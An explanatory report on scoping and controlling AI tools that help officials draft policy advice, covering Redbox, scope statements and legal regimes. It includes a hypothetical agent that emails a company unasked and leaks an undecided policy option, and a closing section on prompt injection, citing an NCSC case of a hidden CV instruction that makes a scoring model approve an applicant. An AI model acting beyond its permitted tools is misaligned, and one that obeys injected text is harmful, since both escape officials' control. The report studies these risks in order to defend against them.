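# Limiting and reviewing AI systems that advise government policy-makers

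## What AI advisers do in government and where advice becomes decision

Advisory AI is an AI system whose output informs a person's policy decision. Officials in several governments now use such systems to search evidence, summarise responses to public consultations, draft briefings and list options for ministers. The output goes into a paper that someone reads before choosing what the government will do. Most of these systems are built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and are often connected to a department's own documents. Governments also use software to assess benefit claims or select tax returns for inspection, but its output affects individual citizens' cases rather than policy.

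### The path of a policy paper

In British government, the central document is the submission, in which officials give a minister evidence, options and a recommendation. In an invented but ordinary case, a minister wants to know why new wind farms wait years for a connection to the electricity grid and what the government could do about it.

1. The minister's private office, the small staff who manage what reaches the minister's desk, passes the question to a policy team. An official there types a version of it into the AI system. "How can we shorten the queue?" is already narrower than what the minister asked.
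2. The system searches a set of documents (regulators' reports, earlier submissions, consultation responses) and returns a summary.
3. The official asks for options, and then for a first draft.
4. The official corrects the draft and adds costs and legal advice. Senior officials challenge it, and the submission goes up.
5. The minister reads it, questions the officials and chooses an option.
6. Officials carry the choice out. They write to the regulator, draft regulations, announce the change and release money.

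AI clearly enters at the second and third stages. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, published by the Institute for Government in early 2025, describes a live demonstration in which Redbox, an internal UK government tool, analysed a document on problems with the National Grid and summarised ideas from a regulator's report for fixing them. AI can also enter at the fifth stage, because a minister can put the same question to a language model while officials are still writing. The Institute for Government says that a minister who knows more can challenge officials better, but may also grow attached to a superficial talking point, and that the private office loses some of its power to decide what the minister should look at first.

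The minister formally makes the decision at the fifth stage. Whether it is really made then depends on how much the earlier stages left open and whether anything has already been sent out.

### How the systems work

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains to policy-makers how a language model produces text one small piece at a time. The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts them into lists of numbers. The model uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the pick involves chance, the same question can produce different answers.

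The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, then on smaller sets that improve it at particular tasks, and finally adjust it to fit human preferences and safety requirements. The output will mostly lack whatever the training text lacked, and ideas common in the text will come up more readily than rare ones. Fourie and colleagues compare the model to a calculator, with the large qualification that the model returns a plausible continuation of the text, not a reliably correct answer as a calculator does.

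A language model on its own has no access to documents such as last month's submission on grid connections. In retrieval, software searches a collection for passages that match the official's question and adds them to the model's input for it to answer from. The official can then check the answer against those passages, but the search may have missed an important document, and the summary may distort the ones it found. Whoever chooses which collections are searched also decides which documents a draft can draw on.

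A tool call is a request by the model that other software do something, such as search a database or send an email. The model only writes the request, as text in an agreed format. A separate program reads the request, runs it, and adds the result to the model's input. Because this program is separate from the model, it can also block the request.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of tool calls to reach a goal. The Institute for Government gives the example of a system that searches the internet for good information on benefits reform and compiles the findings into the first draft of a submission. A person using a chat assistant reads each answer and decides what to do next, whereas an agent's own output determines its next step and the person may see only the final result. The same model can serve in either role, depending on which tools the surrounding software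 offers and how often it stops to wait for a human. Product names don't reliably show which role a system has, because an "assistant" that searches files already makes tool calls and needs only permission to send mail to act outside the conversation.

In early 2025 the Institute for Government described AI agents as a likely future development. They have since become ordinary enough that Loosemore (2026), in *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need*, wants government teams to have a mandate to learn how agents use public services.

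### Who advises, who decides and who answers

The Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854, the founding document of Britain's permanent civil service, said officials should "advise, assist, and, to some extent, influence" ministers. Ministers make the decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Yong (2026), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, calls ministerial responsibility the dominant constitutional doctrine and the basis of civil servants' primary duty, which is to support ministers. He finds the rival view that officials owe a higher duty to the Crown or the state unconvincing. On his account, officials therefore have no mandate of their own to appeal to when their advice turns out to be wrong.

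The law does not cleanly separate officials who advise from ministers who decide. Under the Carltona principle, which comes from a 1943 Court of Appeal case, the law draws no distinction between the decisions of officials and those of ministers, because civil servants have no legal personality separate from the minister. Dame Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and the UK's most senior civil servant, restated the principle in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November (Romeo, 2026), and called it the core principle under which the service still operates.

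A letter from a fairly junior official can itself be the minister's act, which complicates controls on advisory AI because advice can become a decision before it reaches the minister. It also seems to follow that the software's output can become such an act only through an official. The principle as Romeo states it covers civil servants, and a language model is not one, so it gives no ground for a system to decide anything in a minister's name.

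The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an advisory body on ethics in British public office, held a seminar to find out what assurances office holders would need before they could be comfortably accountable for advice and decisions that AI had produced or helped to produce (*AI Seminar Summary Note March 2024*, 2024). Fourie and colleagues argue that a specific person must be answerable for each decision to which the model contributed, and that nobody can pass the responsibility to the model. For a submission, that person is the owner, the named official who answers within the department for an AI-assisted paper. The minister remains accountable outside the department.

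Other countries divide official and political roles differently. According to Prospect's *The case for a non-political British civil service*, the UK is one of a minority of democracies with a non-political service; in most, top officials change with the administration, and in many European countries unelected people hold posts that Britons would regard as political. Departments in those countries cannot simply copy a control that assumes a neutral official and an elected minister. They first have to work out who answers publicly for the decision, then design the control around that person.

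### How common the practice is

The largest set of British figures comes from the Civil Service People Survey for 2025, which drew responses from 343,961 officials in 102 bodies. According to the news aggregator behind HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, 27 per cent of respondents said that AI tools saved them an hour or more a week. Some departments reported far more:

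| Body | Respondents reporting an hour or more saved each week |
|---|---|
| Science and technology department | 57% |
| Business and trade department | 54% |
| Treasury | 50% |
| Energy department | 49% |
| Foreign Office | 48% |
| All respondents | 27% |

The survey asked how much time people thought they had saved, although press coverage treats the results as rates of use. The 27 per cent therefore excludes an official who used AI daily but saved only ten minutes, and can include one who overestimated the saving. The question also did not distinguish drafting a submission from tidying up an email. Still, policy work is a large part of the job in all five departments, so the average for the whole service probably understates how often AI is used in preparing advice to ministers.

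Some of this use happens outside departmental systems. HeadTopics also reports that the Mail on Sunday photographed a Downing Street aide on a train using ChatGPT to make a speech by the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, more emotive. Although a speech is not a submission, the episode shows that an outside tool can be used on the Prime Minister's work without any official process.

Ireland's public service has adopted AI unevenly and uses it mainly to draft, summarise and process documents, according to a Department of Public Expenditure paper for a Cabinet subcommittee, reported by the Irish Times. The department wants to replace this dispersed use with a co-ordinated national capability. Singapore's government already gives its officials common tools. The Institute for Government describes Pair Chat, for emails, research and ideas, and Ideathon, which lets the user adjust how creative the answers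 should be.

### The case for wide use

Advocates of AI in policy work begin by arguing that people make policy badly without it. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) writes that more than once she watched four men from the same school produce a policy overnight in a Downing Street room, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning.

Her main example unfolded more slowly and cost far more. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform that handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies paid by results. The ministry forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit but ran no pilot. Data on reoffending takes two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute it to a particular provider, so the ministry was paying for a result it could not properly measure. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the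 number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Gilbert thinks that failures of this kind nearly always result from questions nobody asked, and that anyone working in the field could have explained the flaw in the contracts.

Officials can use a language model to raise such questions with little effort. They can also use it to search more text than a team could read and, Fourie and colleagues add, to look for bias in their own interpretations. The Institute for Government expects officials to use the time saved for work the model cannot do, such as spending days in a hospital to learn which targets the staff have found ways to game. It considers the benefits too large to ignore, and warns that if the civil service does not shape the use of these tools, officials will use them haphazardly, which is riskier. One drawback it sees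 is that the models take over the gathering and synthesising of evidence, through which junior officials have traditionally built their expertise.

Gilbert's own example limits the argument from bad policy-making, though the argument is strong. Probation staff objected to Transforming Rehabilitation, and in 2016 the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs that examines spending, warned that the payment model could not work. The knowledge existed, but the people in charge did not act on it. An AI system that finds the right evidence in seconds does not help an official who lacks the standing to press it on a minister.

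Wider use nonetheless has support at the top of the civil service. Loosemore reports that Romeo's lecture proposed small Frontier Teams inside departments, authorised to rethink public services and the internal processes behind them, and that she made "appropriate guardrails" the overriding principle. Guardrails for advisory AI have to prevent the system from taking action itself, accessing data it should not, or determining the outcome by how it frames the choice.

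### When the system acts

Suppose the team working on grid connections uses an agent with access to a mailbox. While drafting the options, the agent emails the network company to ask for a cost estimate. The email mentions that the minister is considering charging developers for their place in the queue, although the minister has not yet seen the submission. The company reasonably takes a message from a government address as the government's position, given how the law treats what officials do. The idea is now effectively public, though nobody decided to disclose it. A chat assistant that couldn't send email could have drafted the same message, but an official would have had to read it and send it.

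### When the system reaches data it should not

Sensitive data can leak in two ways. A search tool may pull a passage from another team's restricted paper into a summary for readers who have no right to see it, possibly without the marking that would have warned them. Or an official may paste sensitive material into a tool whose supplier keeps it. Fourie and colleagues note that information entered into a model may be stored or used to train future systems. Both leaks can happen without a software malfunction, the first because someone gave the search too much access and the second because an official was in a hurry.

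### When the system settles the outcome by framing it

The third failure can occur even when every permission is set correctly. In the grid case, the system might read only the documents it should, send nothing to anyone, and return three options: charge developers for their place in the queue, remove stalled projects from it, or build more lines. All three are sensible and appear often in the literature. The system omits the most political option, which is to steer new wind farms to places where the grid has room and tell some regions that they will get none. The official checks the figures, finds them right and sends the paper up. The minister freely picks the second option from a list that lacks the fourth.

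The Institute for Government says that a first draft may implicitly rank some political principles above others, and that an official who does not examine that ranking will build it into a recommendation that runs against the minister's own views. It adds that models tend to give standard answers unless the user pushes them. The options a model lists also depend partly on chance. A second run of the same question might have included the missing option, but the minister sees only one run.

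Human officials frame choices too, and some do it deliberately. The Institute for Government says that checking a model's work is similar to checking a colleague's, which is true of facts and figures but less true of omissions. Senior officials and ministers test a recommendation by asking its author why she reached it. An official who considered the regional option and rejected it can explain why, but one who never thought of it because the model's draft left it out can't explain its absence and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. An auditor who checked the access settings and activity logs for this submission would find them in order.

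## Deciding and recording what the system may do

An auditor can say that an AI system has outgrown its role only if somebody wrote the role down first. The scope statement is that written record. It lists the tasks, data, users and actions that a department allows, along with those it rules out, and for a small policy team it fits on a page. The team working on grid connections might write this one:

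| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Find passages in the named collections; summarise documents; group consultation responses by subject; draft the background and options sections of a submission |
| Excluded tasks | Write the recommendation; estimate costs; state the law; draft messages to anyone outside the department |
| Highest data sensitivity | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, but no market-sensitive information about named companies |
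| Users | The nine members of the policy team and their two reviewers |
| Tools | Search of three named collections; no internet search, email or calendar |
| Permitted uses of the output | Working notes; text in a submission once its owner has checked it against the sources |
| Owner | The deputy director for networks answers for the system; each submission names its own owner |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or purpose change |

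### Writing each item

Permitted tasks work best as a verb and an object, such as "group consultation responses by subject". An entry like "support policy development" is so broad that nobody can breach it. The list of excluded tasks should name the requests that users will be most tempted to make. Anything missing from the permitted list is already forbidden, but officials drift from permitted tasks into similar ones, such as from grouping responses to ranking the arguments in them. The grid team rules out cost estimates because a language model produces a plausible but wrong figure as readily as a correct one.

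OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a British marking for the more sensitive material within OFFICIAL, the lowest of three classification levels. The level alone is rarely enough to decide what may go into the system. For example, news of a company's connection date could move its share price, so the team keeps it out even where its marking would allow it.

The entry for users names people or posts, so that adding someone is a visible change. The entry for tools lists every collection the system can search and every action it can request. A product name is not enough, because suppliers add functions to existing products. Fourie and colleagues warn that these added tools often arrive switched on by default, under terms that can change without notice.

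The statement needs an item on how output will be used as well as one on tasks, because the same summary can be a harmless working note or the only account of a consultation that a minister reads. It also needs a rule on disclosure. Fourie and colleagues advise fuller disclosure as the model's role moves from improving the language of a text to contributing to its substance. They follow this advice themselves, disclosing that a model helped to collect and synthesise their sources, critiqued parts of the document, wrote the first draft of a summary table and helped with the final edit.

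An expiry date on the permission makes somebody decide whether to continue. Some changes should end the permission early. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, helps identify them. It defines a "significant modification" as a change that alters the system's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation become misleading. A new purpose can qualify even if the software stays the same.

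The CRAFT principles of Fourie and colleagues (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) are a useful check on a finished statement. Rigour means treating output as unverified until someone has compared it with the original sources, and accountability means naming a responsible person. The grid team's page covers both. It covers control only in part, because it sets out what the model is for and what information it may use, but not how the team would stay able to do the work without it. It leaves out fairness, which would have officials ask at each stage whom the model has under-represented and then look for other sources. In the grid case, the people under-represented might be residents of places where the new lines would run. The paper reports no trial of the principles, so they are useful for prompting such questions, and a department still has to turn the answers into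 rules.

### The Redbox record

British central departments already have to publish something close to a scope statement. The UK Government's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* requires them to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public template for documenting the algorithmic tools used in their decisions. The Department for Business and Trade published its record for Redbox, *DBT: Redbox*, on 16 October 2025. The department had built its own version of Redbox from the Cabinet Office's open-source code. In February 2025, about 200 people were in the trial, with around 50 active each day. The trial was due to end on 31 March, more than six months before the record was published.

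Redbox answers questions using passages it retrieves from documents the user uploads, and it can also draw on GOV.UK and Wikipedia. Software first works out whether the user wants a search, a summary or a conversation. It discards any passage that scores below 0.65 for similarity to the question (the maximum is 1), and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model writes the answer from the rest.

The department considers Redbox well suited to summarising long policy documents and briefings, finding information in internal guidance, exploring a topic through questions, and drawing several sources together. It says Redbox is not designed for:

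- real-time decisions, or "mission-critical applications where errors could have severe consequences";
- "highly sensitive or classified information that requires stringent security measures";
- tasks that need advanced reasoning, planning or decision-making.

Most of the grid team's eight items have a counterpart here. The Chief Data Officer is the senior responsible owner. The trial has an end date, though the permission itself does not. The entry on sensitivity is the weakest. The department approved Redbox for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material and expected staff to upload trade negotiation strategy and papers on trade disputes. One part of the record therefore permits an official to upload a negotiating strategy with that marking, while another may prohibit it, depending on what "highly sensitive" means. The third exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the design, in which the model chooses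 among several tools and how to combine their results.

The department says that nobody acts directly on Redbox output without human oversight, but acknowledges that the output "may influence and shape the decision-making process" through the selection and presentation of information. This is the framing problem from the grid case. The department's safeguards against it are citations, a button for reporting bad answers, advice to verify everything, and training that it describes as fairly minimal. Readers can't tell from a citation that the summary has left out a document.

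### Which clauses software can enforce

Some clauses work even if users forget them, but others depend almost entirely on what users do. The table shows which parts of the main Redbox clauses a department could build into the system and which it has to ask users to follow.

| Clause | What software can do | What rests on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Only trial members have access | Refuse other accounts | Not running searches for colleagues |
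| Users see only their own uploads | Tie each file to one account | Care in passing on the answers |
| Sources are uploads, GOV.UK and Wikipedia | Offer the model no other search tool | Uploading a fair selection |
| Nothing above OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | Reject files with a higher marking | Unmarked files and retyped text |
| No mission-critical use | Very little | Recognising such a use and stopping |
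| Verify all outputs | Supply citations and log which ones the user opens | Reading and understanding the source |
| A human decides | Give the model no means to send, publish or approve | Thinking before adopting the answer |

A program can check an account, a file's marking or the destination of a message. It cannot check why an official wants a summary. Clauses about purpose therefore need wording precise enough for a person to audit, and "mission-critical" fails that test. Two officials could disagree in good faith about whether a brief on steel tariffs qualifies, and an auditor would have no means of settling it. A testable version might read:

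Users may not take figures, statements of law or recommendations from Redbox for a paper that needs a minister's decision within 24 hours, or that proposes to impose, change or lift a tariff. For these papers they may use it only to find documents, which they must open and read. The owner records on the cover sheet whether the paper falls into either group. Each quarter an official from outside the team picks 20 such papers and compares them with the stored Redbox conversations. Any use of the prohibited material is a breach.

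The thresholds are invented, and a department would choose its own. The rule and the check now refer to things an auditor can find, such as a deadline, a tariff or a sentence that appears in two places. The check is feasible because the department keeps a copy of every Redbox interaction, which staff with permission can consult. The check would miss an official who used another tool or thoroughly reworded the model's recommendation. The new clause is also narrower than the old one. It does not cover a slow and damaging mistake about product safety standards, so the department would have to add categories as it learned where errors cause harm.

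### The legal tests

The scope statement should also record which legal duties attach to the system. Each of the main regimes has its own trigger.

| Rule | What brings a system within it | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on listed interests | Issued April 2025; agencies had a year to document the required safeguards |
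| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision about a person, using personal data, without "meaningful human involvement" | Relevant provisions in force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A place in one of the Act's high-risk categories | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | It makes or supports an administrative decision | In force since 2019; revised June 2025 |
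| Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government | A use that meets the policy's risk criteria | Version 2.0 took effect in December 2025 |

Under the American test, a use of AI is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of six interests. The agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer appeals. It must also write an impact assessment and have someone who did not help develop the system review it. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply. A small, time-limited pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

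OMB doesn't explain in its definition what makes something a principal basis. Kupor (2026), who heads the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees federal employment, offers a reading in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. He calls the question "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on what in fact justifies the decision. For example, if a model drafts a job description and the responsible official independently reviews it against the governing standards, revises it and adopts it, her review is the justification and the draft is a starting point. If she adopts it without substantive, documented review, the draft is the justification and the agency should treat the use as high-impact. The same applies when an official rejects an applicant and gives reasons that merely restate the model's.

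Kupor's guidance covers only hiring. It is his agency's view, and the OMB memorandum prevails if they conflict. Still, his question also works well for a submission. An auditor can ask whether the owner of the grid paper could defend the recommendation from the source documents alone, without the model's draft. An obvious weakness is that an agency can avoid the safeguards by documenting reviews that barely took place. Kupor partly anticipates this in his template for recording the classification, which has the agency revisit the decision if an audit shows that the review controls aren't working as described.

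The British test applies to decisions about identifiable people. If nobody is meaningfully involved in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, the organisation must tell that person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The test doesn't cover a minister's choice between ways of running the grid queue, because that isn't a decision about an identifiable person.

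Article 14 of the EU Act puts the first duty on the company that builds a high-risk system. The company must make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that gives reason to doubt it), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The high-risk list includes uses in employment, education, essential services, policing, migration and the courts, but not drafting policy options for a minister. The dates in the table come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under the original Act, most of these duties would have applied from August 2026.

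Canada's directive covers more advisory systems, because it includes those that only assist an official's judgement. The official must still be making an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive grades systems from level I to level IV by their likely impact and requires a human to make the final decision at the top two levels. Australia's policy has broader criteria, which cover risk more generally than decisions about one person. For uses that meet those criteria, it phases in requirements for a named owner, an entry in an internal register and an impact assessment.

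### How much policy advice the rules reach

The British Act, the EU list and the Canadian directive mainly protect individuals about whom the state decides something, and largely leave general policy advice alone. The American memorandum is broader. Three of OMB's six interests belong to "an individual or entity", which includes companies. The others are health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety, and strategic assets, none of which requires an affected person. An American counterpart of the grid submission could concern critical infrastructure, and the definition would cover its AI draft if that draft were a principal basis for the decision.

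In practice, the first step probably excludes most advice from the high-impact category. On Kupor's reading, a draft is not the "principal basis" for a decision if an official reviews it and justifies the recommendation independently. He also treats the analysis of completed hiring across a whole programme as generally not high-impact, because it leads to no decision about an individual and only informs improvements to the process. That description largely fits policy analysis too. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, which is not exhaustive, names operational functions such as traffic control, medical diagnosis and benefit decisions. OMB recognises that AI creates risks when it "merely informs" a decision, even if the people involved don't know how far it influenced them, but it makes the safeguards mandatory only for high-impact uses.

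It is also harder for outsiders to learn how officials use ordinary drafting tools. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them certify common uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without describing each one, unless the use is high-impact. An official's use of a commercial chatbot to draft policy options might appear in the public record only as part of a general certification.

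One American rule does apply regardless of who is affected. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance with those principles in their contracts for language models, and to give users a way to report outputs that breach them. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Officials might be able to report a list of options whose framing is slanted, but they have to notice the slant first, and the rule doesn't cover the omission of an option that nobody thought of.

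British guidance covers policy advice too, but official sources conflict on whether the Playbook of February 2025 is still current. The fourth of its ten principles is meaningful human control, including human validation of "any high-risk decisions influenced by AI". In March 2026 a peer asked what guidance officials had on using generative AI to draft policy advice. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd of Effra's reply that the AI Knowledge Hub, launched in May 2025, supersedes the Playbook. Yet the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* listed an update to the Playbook's section on buying AI for April 2026, and in June the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector* still referred readers to the Playbook. In July 2026 the ten principles on the UK Government's Hub still required humans to validate all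 high-risk decisions influenced by AI. It is safest for a scope statement to cite the Hub and the date it was read.

The principles don't specify whether a submission counts as a high-risk decision, so the department has to decide. It could classify submissions by the money at stake, the number of people affected and how hard the decision would be to reverse, and require a second official to review any above a chosen threshold. That would close the gap left by the laws that focus on individuals, at least within the department.

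Such a local rule can also carry more legal weight than national guidance. English public law generally holds an authority to its own policies unless it has good reason to depart from them. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a February 2026 opinion for the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, three barristers think it unlikely that this duty applies to the Playbook as a whole. They think it would apply to a specific policy on AI in asylum decisions if the Home Office issued one.

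### What administrative law adds

Administrative law governs how public bodies make decisions, including decisions that affect everyone at once, so it covers some of the general policy that the AI rules do not.

In the United States, an agency that makes a regulation must normally publish the proposal, disclose the technical studies and data that informed it, and invite comments. It must then explain the final rule well enough for a court to find the reasoning sound. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, Skerry says that an agency that used AI might have to explain to a court the product's purpose and design, how staff prompted it and how they checked its answers. She describes plans at the Department of Transportation to write regulations with Google's Gemini, and quotes its general counsel as saying, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." Public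 Citizen opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, so Skerry has reason to read the law strictly, and she accepts that nobody yet knows whether a rule written with AI would survive a challenge. But the requirement to explain a rule's reasoning is well established, and an agency cannot meet it by saying that a model produced the text.

English law has no general duty to give reasons, although statute or fairness often requires them. The duties around consultation are firmer. The courts expect a public body that consults to do so while its proposals can still change, to give people enough information and time to respond, and to conscientiously consider the responses. Using AI summaries most directly affects that last duty.

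The barristers' opinion deals with a related problem in asylum cases, where the Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise applicants' interviews and another to search information about the countries they fled. In the pilot, 9 per cent of the interview summaries were inaccurate. In the barristers' view, the human decision-maker must properly consider a relevant matter even if a tool has already taken it into account. They accept summaries as an aid to officials who also read the source material in full, but see a problem when an official relies on the summary instead and it omits something relevant. They argue that the Home Office has to assess such tools' accuracy, their effect on the quality of decisions, the risk of bias and the alternatives before adopting them, and then keep monitoring them.

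Courts scrutinise asylum decisions, which concern fundamental rights, unusually closely, and give ministers more room on general policy. A minister also doesn't have to read 4,000 consultation responses, because officials may summarise them. But in a 2005 case brought by health-food retailers against the Department of Health, the Court of Appeal refused to treat ministers as knowing whatever their officials knew, so a summary has to contain the points that the minister is legally bound to consider. An official who has read only a model's summary cannot tell whether it contains those points.

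The equality duty also applies to general policy, so British public bodies must have due regard to how their policies affect groups protected by the Equality Act. The barristers quote the Court of Appeal, which said in a ruling on police facial recognition that the duty helps to reassure people that someone considered their interests before a policy took effect. A model can draft the equality assessment, but the decision-maker must personally have due regard to the policy's effects.

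For the grid consultation, the team could write these duties into the scope statement. The system may sort responses by subject and extract quotations. Officials read in full every response from a network company, regulator or local authority, and a random sample of the rest. The submission states how many responses officials read and how many only the system processed.

### Choosing the method

How the system sorts those responses can change what the minister learns from them. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) compares four methods on the same 63 English-language United Nations documents about artificial intelligence, dated 2017 to 2024. The task was thematic analysis, in which an analyst labels meaningful passages with short codes and then groups the codes into themes.

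| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The standard of depth for the comparison |
| Statistical topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together | 14 rough topics, without quotations |
| Custom version of GPT-4 in a chat window, following a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes |
| Script that sent each document to a GPT model automatically | 473 codes with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to 9 |

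All four found the same broad subjects: human rights, ethics, security, international cooperation and sustainable development. The experts also noticed implicit relationships and unstated assumptions in the texts, while the models missed important context. Turobov and Coyle thought the chat-window method best balanced depth and breadth, although the model sometimes produced spurious output, followed instructions inconsistently and needed manual checking throughout. *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024) describes their earlier pilot of the method, with Harding.

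The automatic script is the most instructive case for a department. It analysed each document separately, so it returned many versions of the same theme. The researchers wrote criteria for reducing the 57 themes to 9, which took one pass to merge themes and another to resolve overlaps. They then checked the remaining themes against the codes and quotations. They argue that whoever writes the criteria decides which themes exist. In the grid consultation, one criterion might merge "unfair to rural areas" into "concerns about location", and the complaint about fairness would lose its own heading even though every quotation was accurate and nobody had falsified anything.

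Turobov and Coyle conclude that no technical criterion settles which method to use, and that the choice is a governance decision about speed, cost, depth and oversight. They want each department's accountable officer to sign off the method and its trade-offs, along with a clear rule on whether documents may be sent outside the department. This rule matters because both methods that worked at scale and supplied quotations sent the documents to a commercial supplier. They would make the chat-window method the default, with the model doing the first coding and analysts developing the themes. They treat the written protocol as a governance document. It fixes the model's role, the steps, the output format and the rule that every code carries a quotation.

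The study supports the argument about responsibility better than the ranking of methods. It used one set of public documents on one subject. The researchers designed the protocol whose results they preferred, and a larger number of codes doesn't show that an analysis is better. The chat-window trial also used a 2024 model, which ran into limits on very long documents, and later models may well miss less context. Even with a better model, someone would still have to choose the merging criteria and answer for the themes that reach a briefing. The grid team's entry "group consultation responses by subject" is therefore incomplete until the scope statement also names the method, attaches the protocol and specifies who may change it.

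## Preventing the system from carrying out decisions

The grid team's scope statement forbids the system to draft messages to anyone outside the department and gives it no email tool. The ban on drafting fails if an official asks for such a message and the model writes it. Even then, the model can't send the message, because no software connected to it can do so.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

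Developers usually give an assistant a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of the user's question. A department could write "do not send emails" there. This makes the model less likely to write a request to send an email but can't rule it out, and other text in the input can make such a request more likely.

If the program that runs the model's tool calls can send mail from a mailbox, it will send any correctly formatted message the model requests, even if the system prompt forbids it, because the program doesn't check requests against the system prompt.

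A permission control is a check outside the model, in ordinary software, that gives the same result whatever the model writes. To stop an assistant from sending email, a department removes the mail function from the program and withholds the login. Deleting the function's description from the prompt isn't enough, because the program would still run a correctly formatted request. Removing the function also achieves little if the assistant can still reach a mail service through a more general tool, such as a web browser or a tool that runs code. The general rule, called least privilege, is to give a system only the permissions its approved task needs.

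Software can enforce some rules better than others. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) does not treat a system prompt as an enforceable control, and tests a design in which ordinary code can overrule the model. In 600 test cases, the system had to make decisions under short, illustrative policies on subjects such as data protection and procurement. The code changed the model's decision in 401 cases, correcting 181 wrong decisions and making 137 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose from 41 to 100 per cent where the right answer was always to refer the matter to a person, but fell from 71 to 47 per cent in risk classification, which takes more judgement.

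The test used a small model and one expert's answers, and it concerned decisions rather than tools. Still, it suggests using code to enforce rules on tool use that require no judgement, such as "never send email". Software can't reliably apply "send only uncontroversial emails", so a department that wants that rule needs a person to check each message.

Departments already combine rules and technical blocks for their own staff. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, forbids staff to put personal or OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE data into an AI tool without explicit approval, and warns that the department may block online AI tools until someone makes a business case. The written rule has some force because managers can discipline staff who break it. Since they can't discipline a language model, restricting one requires something closer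 to a technical block.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in a document or web page as an instruction. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The model does so, even though the applicant never had access to the recruiter's system and only wrote text that it would read.

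The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a form and the database runs it. Engineers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. The department's instructions and the applicant's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens. He thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness in language models.

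David C compares the model to a deputy who has authority and can be tricked into using it by someone with less. Developers can make this kind of trick harder by marking outside text as data, or by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions. Filters that look for known phrases are weak, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

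The designer therefore has to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and ask what the attacker would gain. In the worst case, the attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit its actions, and repeats a rule that developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online exchange: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

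The rule is demanding for a policy team. Anyone can answer a public consultation, so a system that reads the responses should have only the powers that the department would give an anonymous member of the public. Lobby groups' reports and letters to the minister also come from outsiders. The UK government guide *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, lists working with documents, emails and PDFs among the new abilities that language models bring, and policy teams handle these materials all day. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, warns that poorly designed AI systems can open new paths to attackers through excessive access, untrusted inputs and automated actions without adequate safeguards. An agent that reads consultation responses and can send email may well have all three weaknesses.

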